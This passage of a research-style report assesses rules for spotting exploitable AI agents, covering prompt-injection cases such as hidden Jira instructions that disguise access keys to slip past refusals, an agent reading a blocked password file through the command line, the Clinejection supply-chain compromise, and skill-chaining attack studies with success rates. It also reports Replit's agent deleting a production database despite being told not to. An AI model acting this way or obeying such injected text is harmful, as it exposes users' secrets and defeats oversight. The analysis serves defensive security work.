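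The attack on Cursor shows how an automated check can make the same mistake. Companies often turn customers' support emails into tickets in Jira, a program for tracking tasks. A stranger could therefore email disguised instructions and wait for a developer to ask Cursor to handle the ticket. Models often refuse to steal access keys, so the instructions gave the keys a harmless name and described them by their first few letters. At least some of the time, the agent searched the developer's files for a key and sent it in a web address.

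Snyk Labs' *What is the “Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click” vulnerability?* (2025) identifies all three legs in this attack, but Snyk's scanner would have missed it. The scanner looked only at servers the user had installed, and the attack also relied on tools built into Cursor. Snyk then extended the scanner to cover those tools.

A restriction on private data can also have gaps. By default, Antigravity refuses to open files that a project marks as off limits. In the demonstration, this restriction blocked the model from opening the file of passwords, but the model then read it through the command line.

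These gaps are a reason to treat a leg as present until someone shows that it is absent. Once researchers had found the outlet, it was often the easiest leg to remove. Salesforce corrected its list and stopped its agent from producing links to untrusted domains. Willison suggested that Notion stop its search tool from accepting addresses. Supabase, a database service, recommends a read-only setting, which prevents an agent from copying secrets into a support ticket that the attacker can read.

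### Attacks that change systems

The Clinejection attack began with the title of a GitHub issue and did more damage than any of the seven demonstrations. Cline is a coding agent whose developers used another agent, Claude Code, to sort incoming issues. According to Willison (2026), the sorting bot ran whenever anyone opened an issue, and its prompt included the issue's title. The bot could also run commands and read and write files.

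The security researcher Adnan Khan told Cline about the weakness on 1 January 2026 and published it on 9 February. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an investigation of the attack, found that the attacker had already come across Khan's public test. The AI Incident Database records that the attacker used the bot and a poisoned cache in the project's build system to obtain the credentials for publishing Cline. On 17 February the attacker released a version that also installed OpenClaw. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says this version was available for eight hours, and LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. Cline called the added software non-malicious and found no evidence that user data had leaked.

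Meta's rule would have flagged the sorting bot, which read strangers' text, had access to a sensitive build system and could run commands without supervision. The trifecta might not have flagged it, because the bot worked on a public project and an assessor might have found no private data. The attacker reached private publishing credentials through the cache, and an assessor would have had to trace that route to see that the bot provided a way to private data.

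Code execution can also happen without fooling the model. In CVE-2025-59536, a repository contains settings that a popular coding agent runs as soon as it opens the project, so an agent whose model resisted every injection would have been just as exposed. Meta's rule still applies, because the agent takes in a stranger's files on a developer's computer and can run code there.

A larger dataset suggests that such attacks are common enough to matter. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) covers 199 incidents, including 76 demonstrated prompt injections. Of those injections, 44 disclosed data and 27 changed systems without authorisation. The trifecta addresses only data disclosure, so the figures support Meta's decision to add changes of state. However, they reflect what researchers chose to demonstrate, and attackers may have different priorities.

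### Damage outside both rules

In July 2025 Replit's coding agent deleted a live production database during a code freeze, although its user had repeatedly told it not to make changes. Nobody had planted an instruction. The agent had access to a sensitive system and could change it, and Meta's rule allows that pair of capabilities. If the agent also read web pages, an assessor might have flagged it, and the required supervision could then have prevented the deletion. This would have been incidental, because the rule is designed to address text from untrusted sources.

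Kumar and colleagues show that such failures make up a large part of the known harm. Of the 487 records in their registry, which covers 2022 to September 2026, 336 concern generative AI systems that acted themselves. The table groups these by how each became public. In a responsible disclosure, the finder tells the vendor about a flaw before publishing it.

| Type of record | Number | With real harm |
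|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in the wild | 56 | 44 |
| Failure with no attacker | 38 | 34 |
| Responsible disclosure | 164 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 78 | 1 |

No attacker was involved in 34 of the 81 harmful cases (42%), and neither rule was designed to prevent these failures. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, untrusted instructions were the root cause of 82 of the 199 incidents. They caused 27 of the 67 incidents involving coding agents, and "wrong target" accounted for another 21.

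Sometimes the attacker is the supplier of a tool. The email package postmark-mcp had 15 clean releases before its developer added code that copied users' mail. The code worked without the agent reading anything from a stranger. *aiAuthZ* also reports that users downloaded tampered versions of LiteLLM, a library for connecting to models, about 47,000 times in three hours. Counting the agent's properties would not have revealed either problem.

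OpenClaw, an agent that people control through messaging apps, has all three capabilities by design. Both rules would flag almost every installation, but owners couldn't tell from the flag which attack to expect. In the ClawHavoc campaign, attackers uploaded malicious skills to OpenClaw's marketplace. A first audit found 341 among 2,857 skills, about 12%, and the known total later reached 1,184. Whether this campaign fits the rules depends on whether a skill counts as untrusted content, which is unclear because users choose to install skills that strangers wrote.

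The session hijack in OpenClaw falls more clearly outside both rules. A conventional web flaw, with a CVSS score of 8.8, let a hostile website take over the connection to a user's agent. An owner who kept strangers' text away from the agent would have satisfied both rules and still been exposed to this attack. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports a similar weakness in Claude for Chrome, where another browser extension could forge a user's click and make Claude read Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. This happened silently if the user had switched on "Act without asking". The remedy in both cases is to verify who is giving the command. *aiAuthZ* attributes seven of 11 cases in a separate collection to failures of identity or authorisation.

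Poisoned memory reverses the earlier comparison, because counting an agent's tools can catch a risk that judging each session separately can miss. Suppose an agent browses the web and saves notes in one session, with no access to private data. In the next session it handles private mail and can send messages, but reads nothing new from strangers. Neither session has all three of Meta's properties unless the assessor treats the notes as untrustworthy. An assessor who lists the agent's tools would flag it under the trifecta, and rightly, because an instruction in the notes could take effect in the second session.

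Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, examines a larger version of this threat, in which many agents carry a dormant instruction until a later message activates it. Researchers have demonstrated the steps separately, but Matsuoka found no public case up to 5 August 2026 that combined them all.

### Why these cases give no false-alarm rate

A rule's false-alarm rate is the share of safe agents that it flags. A list of attacks can't show this rate because it doesn't count the agents that never came to harm.

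Suppose that 80% of successful attacks hit agents with all three legs. If 80% of all agents have all three legs, the flagged agents come to harm no more often than the others, and the rule is useless as a warning. If only 20% of all agents have them, flagged agents come to harm 16 times as often:

(0.8 ÷ 0.2) ÷ (0.2 ÷ 0.8) = 16.

The list of attacks could be identical in both situations. Even a full count of unharmed agents wouldn't settle the matter, because some may be easy to exploit but haven't been attacked. Controlled tests can address that question more directly.

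The 80% would also be unreliable, because people who look for a pattern find more examples of it. Five of the seven clear matches in the table come from Willison's collection of trifecta attacks, and Invariant Labs found the GitHub attack with a scanner built to detect toxic flows. An attack that worked in some other way was less likely to appear in either source.

Larger collections have the same problem. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, published a report on an AI tool every day in August 2025, and nearly all described prompt injections. His website is the largest source in Kumar and colleagues' registry, with 75 of the 336 records on agents that acted, none of which involved real harm. Excluding those 75 raises the share of records with real harm from 24% to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells security products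 for agents, warn that these shares reflect what was collected, not the risk of using an agent, and that people seldom report a protection that worked.

### What OWASP's incident data adds

OWASP publishes a ranked list of the main risks in applications built on language models. The 2026 edition draws on thousands of real-world incidents, according to the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026). Two leaders of the list, Lambros and Wilson (2026), published the analysis separately from the official release, as *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*. They collected 7,714 incidents and used three language models to classify 6,639 of them against 20 categories. The models classified 2,394 as outside all 20.

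About 29 practitioners had scored the same risks by importance. Their ranking agreed only weakly with the incident ranking, and that agreement could have been due to chance. The table shows four of the largest differences, with 90% intervals for the incident ranks.

| Risk | Rank by expert vote | Rank by incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 12 (4 to 18) |
| Poisoning of persistent memory | 4 | 16 (6 to 20) |
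| Exploitation of MCP tool interfaces | 7 | 16 (6 to 20) |
| Misinformation | 13 | 2 (1 to 5) |

Prompt injection still came first in the published list, partly because the experts' votes counted for three quarters of the result. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) quotes OWASP's explanation for the low incident count: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This is plausible, but the count would also be low if criminals rarely used the attack.

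The choice of sources probably matters too. Of the labelled incidents, 6,297 come from databases of software vulnerabilities and only 342 from a database of AI harms. An attack on an agent may never enter a vulnerability database if the vendor doesn't consider it a flaw. For example, when a researcher reported that Antigravity could leak data through images, Google classed this as intended behaviour.

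Disclosure of sensitive information was near the top of both rankings. This category includes leaks with no attacker, such as a user pasting confidential data into a chatbot, so its high rank isn't clear support for the trifecta. Excessive agency, which covers unnecessary tools, permissions and autonomy, rose from sixth to third. None of the 20 categories combines different kinds of access, so the rankings can't show whether the three legs together are worse than their separate risks suggest.

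Researchers can't easily recover the combinations of agent capabilities from existing records. Kumar and colleagues' registry has a field for the tools an agent could use, but it is "unknown" in all 487 records. Ordinary security advisories have no such field. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) reproduce an advisory on a flaw in a language-model package, which gives a title, a description, a class of weakness and the affected packages. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) notes that no standard exists for reporting security incidents involving agents, and proposes what such a report should contain. Testing a combination rule would require each report to state what the agent could read, reach and change when the attack began.

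## How often flagged combinations prove exploitable in tests

Unlike records of attacks, laboratory tests let researchers apply a rule to a whole collection of agents or skills, attack them, and count how often the rule was right. Two 2026 projects, SkillReact and KnotScryer, did part of this with skills from ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace. Neither tested the trifecta or the Rule of Two exactly as written.

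### Precision, recall and the false-alarm rate

Suppose an attacker could exploit 50 of a company's 1,000 agents. A rule flags 45 of those 50 and 190 of the 950 safe ones.

- Recall is the share of exploitable agents that the rule flags: 45 ÷ 50 = 90%.
- The false-alarm rate, which counts only the safe agents, is 190 ÷ 950 = 20%.
- Precision is the share of flagged agents that are exploitable: 45 ÷ 235 = 19%.

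Precision is low here mainly because safe agents outnumber exploitable ones by 19 to 1. At a company where 500 of 1,000 agents are exploitable, a rule with the same recall and false-alarm rate would flag 450 of them and 100 safe ones, and its precision would be 82%. A precision figure from one collection of agents therefore says little about another with a different base rate. (The "efficiency" and "coverage" reported for EPSS are precision and recall under other names.)

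The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) notes that many false positives can overload analysts, and many false negatives can make an automatic detector unsafe to rely on.

Researchers can measure precision by examining only the combinations a rule flags. Measuring recall and the false-alarm rate also requires examining the combinations it passes, which are usually much more numerous, and few researchers have done this.

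### SkillReact's audit of skill pairs

*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examines how often two skills that pass inspection separately form a dangerous pair. The researchers' tool, SkillReact, searches each skill's code and documentation for signs of eight capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over the network. It then looks for ten forbidden combinations.

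Of 1,520 skills, 869 matched a forbidden combination on their own. The other 651 form 211,575 pairs, and SkillReact flagged 47,075 of them, or 22.25%. Some pairs matched several combinations, so there were 78,878 matches in all.

Wang and colleagues then audited 200 hits, 20 for each combination. Two language models gave an opinion on each hit, and a person made the decision. A hit counted as real if both skills truly had the capabilities and the risk was plausible.

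| Combination | Capabilities required | Pairs flagged | Judged real, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | Read files, send data | 33,708 | 2 |
| Environment exfiltration | Read environment settings, send data | 17,808 | 5 |
| Credential theft | Use credentials, send data | 13,568 | 5 |
| Lethal trifecta | Use credentials, read files, send data | 6,996 | 5 |
| System reconnaissance | Read system information, send data | 2,968 | 3 |
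| Privilege escalation | Read environment settings, start programs | 1,176 | 9 |
| Persistent backdoor | Write files, start programs | 1,022 | 5 |
| Dropper | Send data, write files, start programs | 797 | 2 |
| Lateral movement | Use credentials, send data, start programs | 779 | 2 |
| Reverse shell | Receive connections, start programs | 56 | 1 |

With each combination weighted by how common it is, 18.2% of the hits were real (95% interval 11.3% to 27.4%), which would be about 14,400 hits. If a pair's hits tend to be right or wrong together, about 4% of all pairs are risky.

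The low precision is partly due to the detector. SkillReact matches words as well as code, so the phrase "no API keys needed" in a skill's documentation can make the skill appear to use credentials. When a language model relabelled 50 of the skills, its labels for file reading matched SkillReact's barely more often than by chance. An assessor who knew what each tool did would make fewer such mistakes, even with the same list of forbidden combinations.

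The audit is also limited because it relied on one person, who saw both models' verdicts before deciding and upheld all 159 verdicts on which the models agreed.

SkillReact's "lethal trifecta" also omits one of Willison's three conditions. It requires access to private data (credentials and files) and a way to send data out, but not exposure to text from strangers, which Wang and colleagues treat as a matter of how an attack arrives. The result of 5 in 20 is therefore the precision of a two-condition rule, and with so small a sample the true figure could be anywhere from about 9% to 49%. Adding the third condition would flag fewer pairs, and precision would rise if most of the pairs removed were harmless, but we can't tell from the audit whether they would be.

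Excluding the 869 skills limits the result further. Any skill that can both read files and send data fails SkillReact's check by itself, so the pairs include none of the skills that supply most of the trifecta alone. The audit therefore doesn't cover the simpler problem of an owner installing one of those skills.

### Whether models act on the flagged pairs

Wang and colleagues also ran trials with language models to test whether plausible risks could be exploited. In the first set, they described pairs of capabilities to three Claude models and tried to get them to take a forbidden action. The models did so in 17 of 81 trials, each time after a direct or indirect request from the user. No model took the forbidden action in the 27 trials with an injected instruction.

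Zero successes in 27 trials is weak evidence of safety, because the result would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 11% even if the trials were independent. Another 17 trials, with the instruction planted in a file, also produced no successes.

Direct requests gave much more varied results. Wang and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to download a program and run it, using 13 pairs that matched the "dropper" combination. Haiku issued the download command in all 39 trials and the run command in 36 of them. In a stricter rerun with three of the pairs, Haiku issued both commands in all nine trials, Opus 4.7 issued only the download command in eight trials and refused once, and Sonnet 4.6 refused every time.

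A control experiment by Wang and colleagues casts doubt on what the skills contributed, because the flagged combination didn't make compliance more likely. They gave the same dropper request to six models from other companies and changed only the installed skills. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair, and 11 of 18 with the flagged dropper pair.

The combination may still be harmful. The six models had no tools and could only write a reply, so an installed skill couldn't give them any new access. The Claude models did have tools, but these included a command line, which can download, write and run files without any skill. The trials therefore measured how willing a model is to obey a harmful request, while a combination rule concerns what happens when it obeys.

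### KnotScryer's chains

In *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) started from the attack instead. In their opening example, an agent has one skill that reads projects on the code-hosting site GitLab and another that installs and runs software. A stranger writes instructions in a public GitLab issue. The agent reads the issue with the first skill, then uses the second to run the stranger's program.

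Their software, KnotScryer, looks for such chains without running the skills. Like toxic flow analysis, it builds a graph, but it links two skills only if the agent could plausibly carry data from one to the other. This requires four conditions:

- **Compatible:** the second skill can use the type of data that the first produces.
- **Observable:** the agent can see the first skill's output.
- **Controllable:** the agent can supply the second skill's input.
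- **Evidenced:** the skills' own files support the claims about visibility and control.

KnotScryer then searches for paths that lead from private or untrusted data to a forbidden action, such as sending the data out, running code or writing to the agent's memory. It drops a path if something on the way cleans the data or asks for authorisation. For each remaining path, it checks that a marker placed at the start would reach the end. A language model also judges whether a single believable task could connect all the steps.

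Li and colleagues ran KnotScryer on 13,598 skills that ClawHub had labelled clean, and the tool reported 612 chains. They tested every chain on three agent frameworks with three models each. They planted text where the first skill would read it, gave the agent an ordinary task that used that skill, and counted a success if the agent then ran the last skill in the chain. They tried each chain at most twice per pairing of framework and model.

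| Framework | GLM-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 92.2% | 65.0% | 82.8% |
| OpenClaw | 71.7% | 92.3% | 51.1% |
| OpenCode | 93.0% | 68.0% | 96.9% |

The average is 79.2%, far above SkillReact's 18.2%, but the two figures measure different things: one is a person's judgement of plausibility and the other is the result of an attack. The framework also mattered, as Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant of the three models on Hermes and OpenCode but the least resistant on OpenClaw.

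In one demonstration, the agent had a skill that read Outlook mail and another that sent email. The user asked it to check the mail and "handle what's needed". A phishing email in the inbox asked for the audit-related messages, and the agent sent contract amounts and vendor names to the attacker. When Li and colleagues removed the sending skill and repeated the test, the agent refused. Removing the skill took away some of the agent's access, which SkillReact's control did not do, but this is a single case.

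### Is the comparison with simpler methods fair?

Li and colleagues compared KnotScryer with two cruder methods. Tag matching gives each skill rough risk labels and links every possible source of risk to every possible outlet. Of the three methods, it is the closest to counting capabilities. Type matching links skills whenever their data types fit. The researchers used GLM-5.1 to test 500 random candidates from each method.

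| Framework | Tag matching | Type matching | KnotScryer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 40.8% | 44.0% | 92.2% |
| OpenClaw | 7.0% | 9.4% | 71.7% |
| OpenCode | 1.6% | 1.2% | 93.0% |
| Average | 16.5% | 18.2% | 85.6% |

The columns cover different sets of skills. KnotScryer's figures are for the chains it found among all 13,598 skills. The other two methods produced too many candidates on the full set, so they ran only on the 1,062 most popular skills, where KnotScryer found 13 chains.

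Li and colleagues report that all of those 13 chains worked on at least one framework. For tag matching, the share that did so must lie between 41% and 49%. It would be 41% if the successes on other frameworks all repeated those on Hermes, and 49% if none did. For type matching, the range is 44% to 55%. KnotScryer is still clearly more precise on the same skills, but by a factor of about two on this measure, rather than the factor of five that the averages suggest. With only 13 chains, its true rate could be as low as about 75%.

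In the Outlook demonstration, the phishing email named the sending skill, which a stranger would normally have to guess. If the attack text in the main tests did the same, the 79.2% figure would apply to attackers who know what the owner has installed.

In *CompoSkill*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how much naming skills helps an attack. They wrote attacks on 380 workplace tasks in two versions, one naming the skills to use and one describing only the business steps, such as compiling a report and sending it to the auditors. With one framework and the model DeepSeek-V4, the highest success rate for any type of attack was 59.7% with names and 57.7% without. Naming the skills doesn't seem essential, at least for that model.

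Without names, however, overall success ranged from 12.1% to 45.8% across eight pairings of model and framework, well below KnotScryer's average of 79.2%. This doesn't refute the higher figure, because the models and tasks differed and Liu and colleagues counted a success only if the harmful effect occurred. But it suggests that 79.2% is closer to what a well-informed attacker could achieve than to an ordinary success rate.

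### How much KnotScryer misses

KnotScryer's high precision comes with low recall. Tag matching produced 829,462 candidates from the 1,062 popular skills. If 16.5% of those candidates were exploitable, there would be about 137,000 exploitable matches, but KnotScryer reported 13 chains. Taken literally, that is a recall of about 0.01%.

Matches and chains are counted differently, but this could hardly explain a gap this large, since each chain would have to represent more than 10,000 matches. The popular skills form only 563,391 different pairs, so tag matching must have counted some pairs more than once, perhaps in both directions or under several labels. A chain can also contain more than two skills, and KnotScryer limits how many chains it reports for each type of risk.

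The figure of 137,000 also depends on what counts as exploitable. It is an average across three frameworks that gave very different results. Using OpenCode's rate alone, 1.6% of the matches, would give about 13,000. Counting every match that worked on at least one framework would give 338,000 or more. Even 13,000 is a thousand times the number of chains.

The best reason to distrust the calculation is that a test counted as a success if the agent merely ran the second skill. KnotScryer had already checked that the last skill in its chains did something forbidden, but tag matching had only roughly labeled the second skill, so running it may often have done little damage. An unknown share of the 137,000 would then be only minor problems.

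Li and colleagues' own ablations, which remove one part of a method to see what it contributes, avoid most of these problems because they count chains among the same popular skills.

| Version of KnotScryer | Chains found | Success rate with GLM-5.1 | Successful chains per framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four conditions | 13 | Each worked on at least one framework | At most 13 |
| Without "observable" | 126 | 40.0% | About 50 |
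| Without "controllable" | 103 | 33.2% | About 34 |

The lower success rates support Li and colleagues' conclusion that both conditions are indispensable, but only for precision. The looser versions found several times as many working attacks, as the last column (calculated from the other two) shows. Without the "observable" condition there were about 50 on an average framework, so the full version found at most about a quarter of them. KnotScryer had excluded the rest because it classified the first skill's output as not visible to the agent. Either that classification was wrong, or the attack didn't need the agent to see the output.

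For a fixed set of skills, models and attack methods, a researcher could attack a random sample of the combinations that KnotScryer passed and estimate how many exploitable ones it had missed. Li and colleagues say that nobody can measure KnotScryer's recall, because the full set of exploitable chains depends on the agent, the model, the task and the attacker. They are right about recall across all possible attacks.

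If KnotScryer reports a chain, an assessor has good reason to stop the agent, but an empty report is weak grounds for approval. Counting capabilities is better for ruling out data theft than for confirming that it's possible. An injected instruction can't steal data unless the agent has all three trifecta capabilities, so a correctly applied trifecta rule has perfect recall for that kind of theft by definition. In practice, the rule misses cases where the assessor overlooks a capability, and its precision, the share of flagged agents that are actually exploitable, remains an open question.

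### Other tests of prediction

*LatentTriad* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several detectors on 690 pairs of cases built from CompoSkill's tasks. Both cases in a pair have the same skills installed, but only one contains an attack. An adapted version of SkillReact's check flagged 96.8% of the attacks and the same share of the clean cases.

The two figures have to be equal because the check depends only on which skills are installed. Calling the second one a false-alarm rate is a little unfair, since the test measures whether an attack is under way, while a combination rule is meant to identify whether one could succeed. The agent in the clean case might fall to the same attack later. The 96.8% is still a concern because these were ordinary sets of three skills for professional work, and a rule that flags nearly all of them gives an assessor almost no help in telling them apart.

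Yu and colleagues' own detector reads the model's internal states after the model has processed the task and the skills. It caught 93.0% to 97.2% of the attacks and flagged about 4% of the clean cases. But half of the test cases were attacks. If one task in 1,000 were an attack, and a detector caught 95% of attacks and flagged 4% of clean tasks, about 2% of the tasks it flagged would be attacks.

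A checker's false-alarm rate can also depend heavily on which harmless cases it is tested on. According to *ColluSkill* (2026), a checker called ChainGuard cut the success of multi-skill attacks from 69.0% to 22.5% once it could see which other skills were installed, and it still passed 99.5% of harmless workflows. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt ChainGuard and tested it on harmless cases that used the same skills as the attacks, it flagged 43.6% to 46.5% of those harmless cases.

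How often a flagged combination leads to harm depends heavily on the model. In Xie and colleagues' test, where one skill finds a target and another acts on it, attacks on the combined skills succeeded in 91.5% of trials with DeepSeek-V4, 48.1% with GPT-5.5, 4.4% with GPT-5.4 and none with Claude Opus 4.5. Success required both finding the target and acting on it, so the near-zero results for single skills are less informative than they look.

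GPT-5.5 did much worse there than its predecessor. *Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents* (2026) reports a similar trend across three generations of Google's Gemini Flash. The success rate of attacks that combine several tools rose from 72.9% to 79.4% and then 84.5%. More capable models may be better at completing the attack chain. These results contrast with the improvement that developers report on their own injection tests, and they are a reason not to treat the precision of a combination rule as constant.

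Single-skill scanners are more useful than their critics suggest, because removing the skills they flag can also break dangerous combinations. *Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents* tested five such scanners, and none flagged any of 32 tools that were dangerous only together. But a Cisco scanner had marked at least one skill as unsafe in 522 of KnotScryer's 612 chains. An owner who removed every marked skill would have broken most of the chains without knowing they existed, but would probably have lost many useful skills too.

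### What a decisive test would need

An assessor must decide whether a dangerous combination should override a good average score, but existing studies address narrower questions. The combination check and the averaged score agree on most agents, so those agents can't show which should prevail. The informative agents either have all three capabilities and score well on everything else, or lack one of the three and score poorly.

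A researcher could start with a random sample of agents in actual use and add extra agents of those two kinds. Before any attack, two assessors would separately use written definitions to record each agent's scores and which capabilities in the dangerous combination it has. The researcher would then build versions of each agent with one of those capabilities removed, to see whether this stops the attack and how much useful work the agent can still do.

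The attackers shouldn't know how any method rated an agent, and they should get the same number of attempts on each agent. They should be able to adapt their wording, but start with only what a stranger could find out. An attack should count as successful only if private data reaches the attacker's server. The agents also need to process ordinary material, so that the test counts only the effects of an attack. *Silent Egress* (2026) included this check and recorded no requests to the attacker's server in 120 runs on harmless pages.

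Testing the combinations a rule passes takes more work than testing those it flags. *VIPER-MCP* (2026), a study of flaws in individual tool servers, measured both missed flaws and false alarms by using one set of servers with known flaws and another without. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) measured recall against a collection of confirmed vulnerabilities. No such collection exists for combinations, so researchers would have to sample the ones a rule passes. SkillReact passed 164,500 pairs, and Wang and colleagues estimate that about 8,600 of the pairs it flagged are risky. Given that estimate, to support a claim that SkillReact catches 90% of risky pairs, an auditor would have to check a sample of about 520 passed pairs and find none that were risky. That is two and a half times the size of Wang and colleagues' audit.

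Every method should also have to beat a trivial one. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether scanners could spot permissions that an agent didn't need. On F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, the rule-based scanner scored 0.654, but flagging every permission scored 0.601. In one of the six data sources, a rule that looked only at the order of the permissions got a perfect score, because whoever built the data had always listed the necessary one first. A test of combination rules could contain a similar accidental pattern, for instance if all the exploitable agents came from one framework.

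The main comparison would be among agents with all three legs. If those with good scores for logging, user training and supplier reliability leaked as often as the rest, an assessor would have no reason to let those scores offset the combination. If they leaked half as often, the scores would deserve some weight. The researcher would need about 435 agents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between leak rates of 10% and 5% at the usual 5% significance level.

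## Capability thresholds in frontier safety policies

AI developers already use similar override rules. When a model reaches a capability threshold, the developer's safety policy calls for specified safeguards, even if the model looks harmless in other respects. These thresholds are based on a model's abilities rather than its access, and they address mass casualties or loss of control over AI, which are much larger harms than a leaked mailbox. But developers have had to apply them to their own products under commercial pressure, so their record gives some idea of how well an absolute rule works in practice.

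Three policies matter most. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, in effect since 8 July. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, published in April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is still at version 2, from April 2025, though OpenAI promised in August 2026 to revise it.

| Developer | Area | Threshold in outline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known chemical and biological weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use them |
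| Anthropic | Novel chemical and biological weapons | Replaces the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit |
| Anthropic | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Combines heavy reliance, extensive access, and some capacity for autonomy and subterfuge |
| Anthropic | Automated research | Can replace all of Anthropic's researchers, or dramatically accelerates AI progress |
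| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | High: amplifies existing routes to severe harm. Critical: opens unprecedented new ones |
| Google | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation | Adds expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Google | AI research | Has substantially accelerated AI progress, or can automate any team that improves AI |
| Google | Stealth and situational awareness | Google can't rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control |

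### The logic of the triggers

All three policies require safeguards when a model reaches a threshold in any one area, and none of them adds up scores from different areas. For example, a model that reaches OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity needs the corresponding safeguards even if it cannot help with biology.

Within an area, a threshold may require a model to meet any one of its conditions or all of them. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) sets out two alternative conditions for OpenAI's Critical cybersecurity threshold. A model meets the first if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks "without human intervention". It meets the second if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. Each alternative is a combination,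 so the threshold has the same form as Meta's Rule of Two when an assessor lists that rule's properties separately.

Google derives its main thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, by analysing the foreseeable paths to severe harm and looking for the "minimal set of capabilities a model must possess" to cause it. Such a set is close to a minimal cut set in a fault tree. However, the published thresholds mostly describe the resulting harm, so outsiders can't see which capabilities Google thinks must occur together.

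Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI comes closest to the lethal trifecta. It covers systems that are "highly relied on and have extensive access to sensitive assets" and that have a moderate capacity for autonomy and subterfuge, so that they could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where a model could influence the training of its successors and the evidence about their safety. Reliance and access, unlike the capacity for autonomy and subterfuge, depend on how people use the model, so a company could in principle drop below the threshold by removing the model's access, without retraining it.

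The threshold for automated research is more complicated. Let F mean that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Let D mean that Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, A that automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling, and G that the trend seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration. The threshold is met if

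F or (D and A and G).

Doubling the rate means making two years' normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. At double the rate, a year would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Reaching that rate takes more than doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the input doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress. The new rate must also be twice the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models.

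### What follows when a model crosses a threshold

Crossing a threshold seldom means that a developer must abandon the model. It means that the developer has to show that its safeguards are good enough. For Google and OpenAI, the rule for release is roughly that, in every area d,

the model is below the threshold, or R(d) ≤ L(d),

where R(d) is the risk that remains after safeguards and L(d) is the most the developer will accept. Low risk in one area can't offset excessive risk in another. But R(d) is a judgement in which strong safeguards make up for dangerous abilities, so the policies are non-compensatory between areas and compensatory within them.

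The safeguards also apply at different stages. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a system at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, while one at the Critical level also needs them during development. Google requires protection against misuse only before external release, so a model that has crossed a misuse threshold can still be used inside the company. For its research thresholds, Google also reviews risky internal uses, since a misaligned model could do damage within the company.

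For each capability threshold, Google recommends a level of security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. It recommends "level 2+" for the misuse thresholds, level 3 for models that could substantially accelerate research, and level 4 for models that could fully automate it. A model at any Critical Capability Level also needs a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

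Anthropic's commitments vary more by risk. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic promises to keep its existing AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include classifiers that block dangerous requests, controls on who may bypass them, and security measures. For misaligned AI, it promises mainly to report its models' abilities, its monitoring and the level of risk. It also recommends that every developer make a "strong argument" that its systems won't commit catastrophic sabotage, but says it can't commit unconditionally to following its industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't.

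A required safeguard may also fail without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the report of that name, points out that Anthropic had disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers. The threshold had triggered the safeguard, but the protection was incomplete.

### How trade-offs return

Each policy lets a developer weigh factors unrelated to whether its model reached a capability threshold. Google may consider the capabilities and safeguards of other companies' public models. If one of those models is equally capable and poorly protected, releasing Google's model probably adds little risk. Google may also accept weaker security if it matches what others apply to similar models, or if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

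OpenAI may also adjust its safety requirements if a rival lab releases "high-risk" AI, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

Anthropic calls this kind of reasoning marginal risk analysis. If it plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the company must compare its safeguards with competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must then approve the Risk Report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is small. Every Risk Report must also explain whether benefits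 to the world justify the risks.

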